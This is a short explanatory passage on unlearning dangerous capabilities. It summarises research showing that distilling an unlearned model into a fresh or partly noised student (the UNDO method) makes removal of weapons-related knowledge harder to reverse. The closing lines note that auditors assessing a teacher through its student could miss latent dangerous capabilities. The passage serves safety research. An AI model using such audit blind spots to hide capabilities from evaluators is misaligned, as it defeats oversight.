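Losing some of the teacher's abilities can also be useful. *Unlearning* trains a model to stop showing a dangerous capability, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but the capability often returns after a few steps of fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that this happens even when developers train the model to imitate an ideal model that never saw the dangerous material. Two models can therefore give similar answers even though a little fine-tuning would bring out the capability in only one of them.

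Lee and colleagues then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned model. The student learned the desired behaviour but not the hidden capability. Their method, UNDO, distils the unlearned model into a copy of itself whose weights are partly replaced with noise. UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

The important difference is the student's starting weights. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already contains the hidden capability, while a randomly initialised student has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs. Subliminal learning is also strongest when the two models start from the same weights. A top-k loss might remove further traces of the capability from the tail, but Lee and colleagues' result doesn't depend on that.

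The benefit becomes a problem if an auditor uses the student to assess the teacher. A few steps of fine-tuning might not restore any dangerous knowledge in the student, even though they would in the teacher.
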